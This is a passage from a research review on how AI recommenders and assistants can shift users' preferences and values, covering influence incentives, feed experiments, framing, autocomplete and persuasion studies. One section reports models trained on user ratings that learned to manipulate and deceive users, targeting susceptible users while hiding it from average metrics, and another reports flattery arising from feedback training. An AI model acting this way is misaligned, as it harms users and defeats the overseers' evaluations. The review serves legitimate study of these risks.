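This result might be acceptable if the scores are right and the converted Bob's enjoyment outweighs one unpleasant step, but Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument needs two contested assumptions: that a person's good is a sum over moments, and that the scores of different versions of the person are on a common scale. If the original Bob knew how the system would use his scores, he could protect himself by giving conversion −1,000 instead of −100. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in return, and the contest would never end.

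Changing the scale doesn't necessarily remove the incentive either. If we halve the converted Bob's scores, conversion earns 50*H* − 150 and beats leaving him alone starting at four steps instead of three. The original Bob's objection lowers the total only once, so as long as the converted Bob scores each step above the 10 points for leaving him alone, enough steps will make up for it.

The same arithmetic can describe a welcome change. Diana is tired and on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once she is energised, she rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100. These numbers are identical to Bob's, so any formula that uses only the numbers must either change what both of them want or leave both as they are.

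Many people would approve of nudging Diana and be appalled at converting Bob. Others would say that Diana is tired and should be left alone if she wants to be, and Carroll and colleagues take this worry about paternalism seriously. But anyone who thinks the cases differ must be relying on facts missing from the numbers, such as whether Diana and Bob would each accept the process if they learned how it worked. Designers could try to add these facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that they could collect all of them, especially for a system that deals with subjects as varied as hobbies, holidays and politics.

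### Why the length of planning doesn't settle it

Conversion reduces total reward over two steps but increases it over three, so one possible remedy is to train systems to plan only a short way ahead. This helps prevent some kinds of influence. Teaching someone a complex idea or slowly wearing down their resistance takes many steps, and a system that never looks that far ahead in training can't learn to do either. Shorter planning also leaves less time for the gains from influence to outweigh the reward lost at first.

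Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after entering the second. If the system can get a higher average score per step after changing the person than without changing them, and it plans far enough ahead, then every optimal policy will change the person.

Short planning, however, creates other incentives. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later. A recommender that plans one step ahead will always choose clickbait because it doesn't account for that loss, while one that plans further ahead will mostly show real news. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Even with longer planning, the best policy in Carroll and colleagues' example switches to clickbait at the last step, because there are no later steps for a loss of trust to affect.

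A longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so, but it also counts the delayed harms of that influence in the system's score. Which effect matters most depends on the kind of influence, and one system may be capable of several kinds, so engineers can't choose a single horizon that is safe for all of them.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

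If changing the planning horizon can't solve the problem, perhaps changing whose scores count can. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options, some of which resemble systems already in use. They test these on Bob and on Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate it and score each step of that life −10.

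| Objective | Who scores each step | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Rewards changes that raise later scores |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converts him even in a single step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him converted if he starts that way | Locks in early wants |
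| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't improve on how the person would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone, but keeps him converted once he is | Favours clickbait and limits what the system can do |
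| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

A system scored by the person's initial wants gains nothing by changing what the person wants, but Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is the safest approach. The first is lock-in. Suppose a company builds a therapy chatbot from a patient's preferences on the day he signs up, when he approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot will keep encouraging those habits even if he would have come to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, because by then he may sincerely give the same answer. The second is that satisfying someone's initial wants may itself change what they want. A system that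 serves Derek's ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, though he is miserable and no longer wants it.

ParetoUD, short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability", applies the strictest standard: a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person would score it at least as high as doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the system must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The system may still influence people within these limits.

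This would permit plenty of ordinary help, but few big changes are so uncontroversial. Bob's two selves disagree, as do Diana's, so the system must do nothing in either case. Kanwal and Tran object that the standard would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, because doing nothing always passes the test. Carroll and colleagues largely agree, and conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They also note that people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without any such theory.

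### Limiting the size and speed of change

Kanwal and Tran would rather limit influence than try to eliminate it. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI system with what they would be under a baseline, which need not be the absence of AI. For a tutoring program, they suggest comparing it with a human tutor. At each step *t*, the difference between the two is a gap:

gap(*t*) = distance between (expected preferences with the system) and (expected preferences under the baseline)

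Their constraint caps the sum of the gaps at a budget *B* and each gap at a maximum *δ*. The budget is meant to limit how much the system changes someone, and the maximum is meant to limit how fast.

For example, suppose the teacher's weight on time at home would have stayed at 0.40 for twelve weeks under the baseline. One assistant raises it to 0.45 in the first week and keeps it there, so the gaps add up to 12 × 0.05 = 0.6. Another has no effect for nine weeks, then raises it to 0.60 for the last three, so the gaps add up to 3 × 0.20 = 0.6. Both use the same share of the budget, but if the constraint caps the gap at 0.10, only the first assistant meets it.

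But the maximum limits how far the person is from the baseline at any moment, not how fast they move, so a system could move someone the whole permitted distance in one afternoon. Limiting speed would require capping how much that gap changes from one step to the next. The formula also compares average preferences, so if a system were equally likely to push a person in either of two opposite directions, the averages could match the baseline while the person ended up far from where they would have been.

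Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the distance measure, the two limits and the baseline, and each choice is partly moral. They add that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because keeping the person close to that path is then the wrong aim. The constraint also treats Bob and Diana alike, since it measures how much they change and not whether the change is good. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other requirements, such as not making people's factual beliefs less accurate. Converting Bob would fail that requirement, but nudging Diana to exercise would pass it.

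### What experiments on real platforms have measured

Simulations can show that an incentive exists, but measuring how much users change requires studying real people. Researchers have run several large experiments on social media feeds, most of them on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other one. This is an attitude rather than a taste for certain content, an objective or a value.

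Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta ran experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. They showed posts in chronological order instead of using the platform's ranking, limited reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources, or removed political adverts. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), these experiments found no effect on polarisation or on a range of other political attitudes.

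The choice of baseline matters, though. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study from before the 2018 election in which people gave up Facebook altogether. They read less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Someone who sees a reordered feed is still using Facebook. Switching an algorithm off is also different from never having used it, because a person who followed a hundred new accounts on its suggestions will still see their posts in a chronological feed.

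Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have had more varied results. Gauthier and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) switched users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues describe that study's effects on engagement and political opinions as mixed, with no change in affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts further down people's feeds for ten days, which reduced the gap between their feelings towards the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

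Stray and colleagues' own experiment was larger and much longer. They asked research teams to propose rankings that might reduce hostility, chose three and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered, added or removed posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another did the same and also moved insults and outrage down. The other three inserted news from credible outlets, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value. The analysis included 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group that saw the platforms' normal rankings.

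Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person by about one place in a group of a hundred. The gap in feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points. The individual effects were clearest for the ranking that moved outrage down (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The real effect may be larger, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

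The study also found that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The increase on X bears on the theory of influence incentives, which assumes that the system is good at maximising its score. If outside researchers could increase people's time on X while trying to do something else, X's ranking was probably not maximising the time its desktop users spent there.

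All of these effects came from content that researchers chose to show or hide, so they aren't evidence that a platform's algorithm had learned to change people in order to earn more from them later. To find such evidence, researchers could look for a recommender that kept showing people things they were unlikely to click on and then benefited from the result, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's did. They would also need to measure tastes, for example by assigning people to different recommenders for several months, then offering everyone the same varied selection and seeing whether the groups choose differently. Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions, which might support such a comparison, but their main results concern attitudes, experiences and time spent.

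### Training chat models on people's reactions

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. In Bob's case, a single answer that converts him earns +100, while leaving him alone would earn +10. Training can therefore favour flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding inconvenient information, all of which may win the rater over without making the answer better.

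This incentive is limited because each rating usually covers one answer, so the training doesn't reward changing somebody slowly over several months. Carroll and colleagues therefore also list this training method as an example of myopic reward. The raters are often people whom the developer pays to judge answers to questions that aren't their own. A model trained on the reactions of its actual users is closer to a recommender system.

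Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2024 with small language models and simulated users, whose ratings stood in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else, which would make the problem very hard to notice in average results. Further safety training and using another model to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

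This study is the chat equivalent of the recommender simulations. Unlike the social media experiments, it showed a system exploiting an incentive, but it had no human participants, and it measured ratings and the models' behaviour, not anyone's goals. A model can also earn a good rating by telling people what they already want to hear, without changing what they want.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI's account shows that user feedback can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways at a large scale, but not whether the model changed users' goals or values.

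Assistants that remember their users could also affect what people want when there is no score to be gained by it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that keeps an estimate, *M*, of its user's values, *V*. The assistant acts on its estimate, and because the user relies on it, their values move a little towards the estimate at each step. Meanwhile the assistant updates its estimate towards the user's current values:

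new *V* = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*)

new *M* = (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*

Here *α* is how strongly the assistant influences the user, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. The full model also includes friends, random exploration and learning from experience.

Leaving those aside, suppose the teacher's weight on time at home has been 0.4 for years, and the assistant has learned this. Then one of her parents falls ill and the weight rises to 0.6. If the assistant pulls her weight toward its estimate at a rate *α* of 0.3 and updates the estimate at a rate *λ* of 0.1, one step takes her to 0.54 and the estimate to 0.42. The two eventually converge at 0.45, so she loses three quarters of the change. If we swap the rates, they converge at 0.55 and she keeps three quarters of it.

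These values of *α* and *λ* are invented, and nobody has established what they are for real people and assistants. Tomašev and colleagues use the model to argue that strong alignment to a fixed picture of someone's values can hold that person back when their circumstances change, and that assistants should keep adapting. They also assume that people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values. In the teacher's case, the gap closes mostly because her values have moved back towards the estimate, and in the model she would then use the assistant more.

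## Framing, suggestion and the choice of information

An assistant can influence what someone wants even if it isn't optimizing for a score and has no stored profile of them. When the teacher asks what she should think about before leaving her school, the reply has to put some considerations first and leave most out. Even if it doesn't advise her to stay or go, she may come away caring about slightly different things.

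One way this could happen is through the considerations the assistant raises. Psychologists call an idea *accessible* when it comes to mind easily, usually because the person met it recently. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews research in which accessible ideas affected how people interpreted ambiguous information, with the effect weakening over time. If the teacher has just spent ten minutes discussing career growth, she may take a dull staff meeting as a sign that she is stagnating, but she may be less likely to see it that way a week later.

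The wording of a consideration can matter as well. The same drop in salary can be described as a threat to the teacher's security or as an investment in her own business. People often respond differently to the same facts in different words, as they do when a medical treatment is described by its survival rate or its death rate. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. In a separate effect, *anchoring*, an initial value pulls people's later estimates towards it. If the first tutor the assistant mentions is unusually well paid, the teacher's own estimate of what tutors earn may stay too high. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports a looser kind of anchoring, to ideas instead of numbers, among people writing with AI suggestions. Suggestions that appeared while they were working out what to say anchored their thinking around particular framings and affected which ideas felt natural to pursue next.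 The researchers compare this with the way news coverage influences which issues the public thinks are important, and caution that their work is "not strictly causal".

An assistant can also suggest a person's next words or next step, such as the end of a sentence they have begun. According to *self-perception theory*, people without a firm view on something work out what they think partly from what they have done. If a teacher emailing her sister accepts the suggested ending "because I need my independence", she may later treat the sentence as evidence of what she values.

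### Three models that recommended nothing

Rahman and colleagues tested whether an ordinary conversation about a decision affects people's values. They asked 200 US adults to write advice for three people who had posted dilemmas on Reddit in which personal interests conflicted with obligations to others. One could take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city that they and their partner liked. Another, an 18-year-old, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third, a 23-year-old, had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on his rent and on his care for a younger sibling.

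Participants wrote advice on one dilemma at a time and answered a questionnaire about their own values after each. Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. Before writing about the middle one, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each, and could move on after sending five messages or after ten minutes. The researchers gave all three models the same instructions, which named no values and told the models to act as a thinking partner for participants, "never telling them what to recommend". Every chat began with the same message asking for the main things to weigh.

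The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen. To write it, the researchers had the three models restate the considerations already in the dilemma and then had a model merge the results. Because the control group also read AI-written text, the comparison shows what conversation adds to reading but not what effect the reading itself had.

The questionnaire was the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. It contains 57 short descriptions of people and what matters to them, and respondents rate each one from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues split it into three forms of 19 descriptions so that nobody rated the same one twice, and checked on another 100 people that the forms gave similar results. Schwartz's theory sorts most of the values into four groups:

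| Group | What it covers | Side | Descriptions per form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Personal | 4 |
| Self-Enhancement | Achievement, power | Personal | 3 |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Social | 5 |
| Self-Transcendence | Care for others, fairness | Social | 5 |

Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their score for each group. They then calculated how much more weight the person gave to the personal side than the social side:

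personal focus = (4 × Openness + 3 × Self-Enhancement) / 7 − (5 × Conservation + 5 × Self-Transcendence) / 10

A score of zero means equal weight. All four sets of participants started slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47.

After the conversations, personal focus had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Dividing these differences by the spread of scores at the start gives effect sizes (*d*) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, enough to move an average person up by 14 to 20 places in a group of a hundred. The three changes also pointed in nearly the same direction when the researchers plotted all four groups of values together.

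Higher scores for Self-Enhancement account for the shift. Scores for Self-Transcendence fell, but mostly because each score is a rating minus the person's average rating. Someone who rates caring for others 5 when her average is 4 scores +1 on it. If she then rates achievement higher and her average rises to 4.2, her score for caring drops to +0.8, although she still rates it 5. So people came to rate ambition and success more highly, without saying that they cared much less about others.

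By the last dilemma, the gap between the chat groups and the control group was close to zero (−0.06 to +0.08). About two thirds of the narrowing came from the chat groups falling back. The rest came from the control group, whose personal focus rose slowly throughout the session for reasons the study doesn't explain.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that conversation changed which values were active while people made a judgement, not their long-term values. Even a brief change could matter, because people often consult an assistant just before making a decision. But the researchers didn't score which option participants recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed anybody's advice. Participants were also judging strangers' dilemmas. People might be harder to sway on their own problems, because they have thought about them for longer, or easier, because they would talk for longer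 and disclose more.

It isn't clear why all three models moved people the same way. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that the output of commercial models reflects values typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which put more weight on personal achievement. That is plausible, but the models also had the same instructions and opening question. Perhaps people think of personal ambitions when they are asked several times for their own opinion, whoever is asking. Comparing the models with a human partner who follows the same instructions would help to separate these explanations.

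The chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the task than the control group. The live models could raise new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those in the dilemma. Any of these differences could have caused the effect.

Participants' advice resembled their own conversation more than it resembled another participant's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. But borrowing more from the chat, reading more words from the model or rating the model more highly didn't predict a larger shift in values. The advice didn't become more alike across participants either. A reader of all 200 pieces of advice would probably not have noticed that the chat groups had moved in a common direction.

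Rahman and colleagues let the models choose both the considerations and the wording. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to vary only the wording. They had 336 Americans rate on an eight-point scale whether the government should spend less or more on defence, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. All three gave the same budget facts, but one presented cuts as fiscally responsible, another presented spending that way, and the third stayed neutral. Average ratings fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that favoured cuts, rose by 0.18 with the one that favoured spending, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the chatbot that favoured spending differed reliably from the neutral one.

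Wise and colleagues attribute this effect to framing alone, but they also instructed the two partisan chatbots to persuade people. The result concerns a policy preference, not a value. Still, both chatbots appealed to fiscal responsibility to support opposite conclusions, which suggests how wording could change what people want without changing their values.

### Words offered in the middle of a sentence

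Research on biased autocomplete began with writing assistants that don't converse with the user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people replied to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used an editor that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the underlying model, GPT-3, argue that social media is good for society when assisting one group and that it is bad when assisting the other.

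People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and only 11.5% of their sentences were entirely suggested text. Yet those with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). The difference appeared in the first sentence and didn't grow as people wrote. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that people weren't simply persuaded by the arguments.

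The earlier study did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed them to it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed this in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in 2026, with two experiments and 2,582 participants in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote alone, some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

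On a five-point scale, the people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. Self-perception theory doesn't easily explain this, because these people had not adopted the AI's sentences as their own, though the suggestions may still have influenced what they wrote. Williams-Ceci mentions two other possible explanations. People may adjust their attitudes to remove a conflict with what they have written, or the suggestions may fill working memory with arguments for one side, which is close to the idea of accessibility. The experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

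The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the model was GPT-4. People who got biased suggestions shifted their opinions towards the AI's position, while the control group's opinions didn't shift.

Most participants who got biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 study, only 10% of participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were lopsided when it agreed with them, and only 30% noticed when it disagreed.

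Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected warnings to help, since they have worked against misinformation. In their second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", the co-author Mor Naaman said, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

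Knowing about a model's bias may protect people better against open argument than against autocomplete. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a model less convincing in conversation when they think it is politically biased. Perhaps the difference is that people can reject an argument they hear, whereas autocomplete gives them no argument to reject, only a phrase that keeps appearing while they try to think of their own.

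The failure of warnings makes it less useful to tell the teacher how her assistant has influenced her and see whether she still wants to leave. If telling people about an influence doesn't undo it, the fact that she still wants to leave is weak evidence that the plan is her own. Telling her that her school offers part-time contracts should work better than a general warning, because it gives her something new to consider.

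These experiments measured attitudes to public questions shortly after people had written about them. The researchers deliberately made the models strongly biased. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side. The results show what a biased assistant can do, but ordinary autocomplete may have a much smaller effect.

### Suggested next steps

Many assistants now suggest the user's next request as well as the next words. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on query suggestions in online shopping, includes instructions for a model that generates three follow-up options for people to click. The options should narrow a clear but broad request and extend a specific one to complementary or alternative questions. The model must write them from the user's perspective, so each one looks like something the user might have asked.

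The search system in *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025) writes a description of what the user is trying to do and what else they may need. It tracks whether their goal has changed and predicts the questions they might ask next. The system is meant to help users reach their goals, but it works from its own guess about what those goals are.

Suppose the teacher asks how to register as self-employed, and three buttons appear under the answer: "What should I charge?", "How do I find my first ten pupils?" and "When should I hand in my notice?" These questions are useful and none is advice to leave her job, but all are worded as if she had already decided to. "Could I go part-time instead?" would have been just as relevant. Each click is only an instruction, but a month of them could turn a vague idea into an objective without her ever comparing it with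 the alternatives.

People do follow these suggestions. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed about 756,000 exchanges from the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. In 18.3% of exchanges, the person followed a question or suggestion at the end of the model's reply, and in 24.6% they got one and didn't follow it, so people followed about 43% of them. The share of conversations in which the person followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024.

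These figures overstate how much the model steers people, because Karnam and colleagues count answering a clarifying question as following the model's lead. For example, they would count someone who asks for a recipe and then tells ChatGPT how many people are coming to dinner. The researchers also used GPT-4o to label the exchanges, and its labels for steering were right about 75% of the time. The histories record only what people typed, so they don't show whether people's objectives changed.

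An assistant's questions affect what people talk about. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an AI that asks users about their health problem with one that simply answers. People using the questioning AI mostly supplied the details it asked for, which may well have led to better answers, but people using the other AI were more likely to bring up something of their own, change the subject or stop earlier.

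In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people and found that people quickly settled into their ways of expressing requests. How much they explored at the start correlated strongly with their later patterns. If people get used to following suggestions in the same way, the suggestions they see in their first weeks could matter most. But the correlation may simply reflect differences between people who explore a lot at the start and those who don't.

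There seems to be no good experiment on whether suggested next steps change people's objectives. Researchers could randomly give people an assistant with buttons suggesting next steps for someone who has already decided, one with buttons suggesting alternatives, or one with no buttons. Several months later, the researchers would ask everyone what they were working towards and how they had spent their time.

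### Every answer frames the question somehow

Critics of this research could object that no presentation is neutral. Every list has a first item, and every fact has to be put in some words. The fixed text in the study by Rahman and colleagues was also a selection of information. This objection seems correct. The assistant's framing of the teacher's decision is therefore not a fault in itself, since anyone who helped her, including her sister, would have framed it too.

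Human advisers frame things in many different ways, while an assistant may frame them the same way for millions of people. Suppose a million people are thinking of leaving their jobs, and 1,000 advisers each see 1,000 of them. Each adviser's way of presenting the choice raises or lowers the share who leave by ten percentage points, in a random direction. These effects mostly cancel out, so the overall share typically changes by about 0.3 points, or roughly 3,000 people. If all million people instead use one assistant that raises the share by only two points, it affects each person less than an adviser would, but 20,000 more people leave. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same concern about autocomplete and public opinion.

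This answer assumes two things. The first is that assistants lean in the same direction when nobody tells them to. The study by Rahman and colleagues is some evidence of this, since models from three companies moved people the same way. But it covered one kind of dilemma in one country, and the effect had almost disappeared by the next task.

The other assumption, which none of these experiments tested, is that framings vary widely from one human adviser to another. Careers advisers take similar courses, and millions of people read the same newspapers. If most advisers encourage people to stay in secure jobs, an assistant that leans the other way could be correcting a common bias instead of creating one. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group that talked to human advisers.

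Even if both assumptions hold, the answer gives society a reason to worry about a shared leaning, but it doesn't give the teacher one. A persuasive sister may influence her more than a slightly biased assistant does. The remedies differ too. Developers could have their assistants vary the order and emphasis of considerations at random so that the effects cancel out across users, but each user would be as exposed to framing as before. To help the teacher, the assistant would have to present the same facts in more than one way, perhaps once as a question about her career and once as a question about her pupils.

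## Open persuasion and its reach into values and conduct

An assistant can also argue openly. It could tell the teacher that she ought to leave and give its reasons, which she could weigh and dispute. Open argument is not manipulation by most tests, but it may still change people's views and behaviour a great deal. Studies of open argument have involved far more people than studies of framing or autocomplete, and have measured its effects on beliefs about facts, opinions on policy, moral judgements, and what people do with their own money.

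### Beliefs about facts

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of persuasion because people who believe them tend to resist contrary evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its evidence to each person. These discussions lowered belief by about 20% compared with chats about an unrelated topic, and the effect remained two months later. Costello and colleagues also report that participants became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed and changed some of their intended behavior.

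These are changes in belief. Like the teacher's estimate of her income, they could alter people's objectives without touching their values.

### Opinions on policy

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants each debate briefly with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal facts about the participant. When GPT-4 with these facts and the human opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, an 81% increase in the odds. The researchers measured agreement straight after the debate, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasted.

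In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in the result, which had seemed to show that a model gains by knowing its audience. After the correction, the difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal facts was no longer statistically significant. The estimate is so imprecise that the true benefit could be large or zero.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adult participants, enough to detect much smaller differences. Each rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. On average they moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model personal information about the participant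 added only 0.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

Facts, or claims that looked like facts, persuaded people most. Models told to offer evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more agreement. But accuracy fell, and when one version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded.

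In a part of this work that bears on influence incentives, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. They then had the persuading model draft at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but slightly less accurate, and a small one became as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The recommender simulations had shown software learning to change simulated users, whereas here selecting replies for their influence changed real people, although only in their opinions.

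*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. The elite debaters, including four world champions, picked the issues, did paid research beforehand and earned bonuses for doing well. Some came back after coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | How much further AI moved people (points) |
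|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. An assistant that answers the teacher's question about tutors' pay with a page of figures could therefore influence her more than her sister does, whether or not the figures are right.

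When researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Participants had talked with strangers or an AI about issues they mostly had not chosen, and agreeing with a statement did not commit them to anything, so their new opinions may have faded more easily than a plan would.

### Moral judgements

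Moral views are closer to what this report calls values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 53 people in Hong Kong eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved. They then spent five minutes discussing four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift their rating. After the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated the scenarios again right afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

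The chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it chose between them at random.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

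Arguments for leniency didn't significantly change judgements about punishment, and arguments for strictness made them harsher only by the second week. Teng and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and that people decide on punishment in a separate step.

Using a person's first rating to decide which way the chatbot argues creates a statistical problem called *regression to the mean*. Suppose a woman's settled view of the manager is a 6, but she happens to click 8. The chatbot then argues for leniency. Her next rating will probably be nearer 6 whatever anybody says to her, but the change looks like persuasion. Somebody who first clicks too low will drift upwards in the same way, while the chatbot argues for strictness. The average for the harmless chats could conceal this, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

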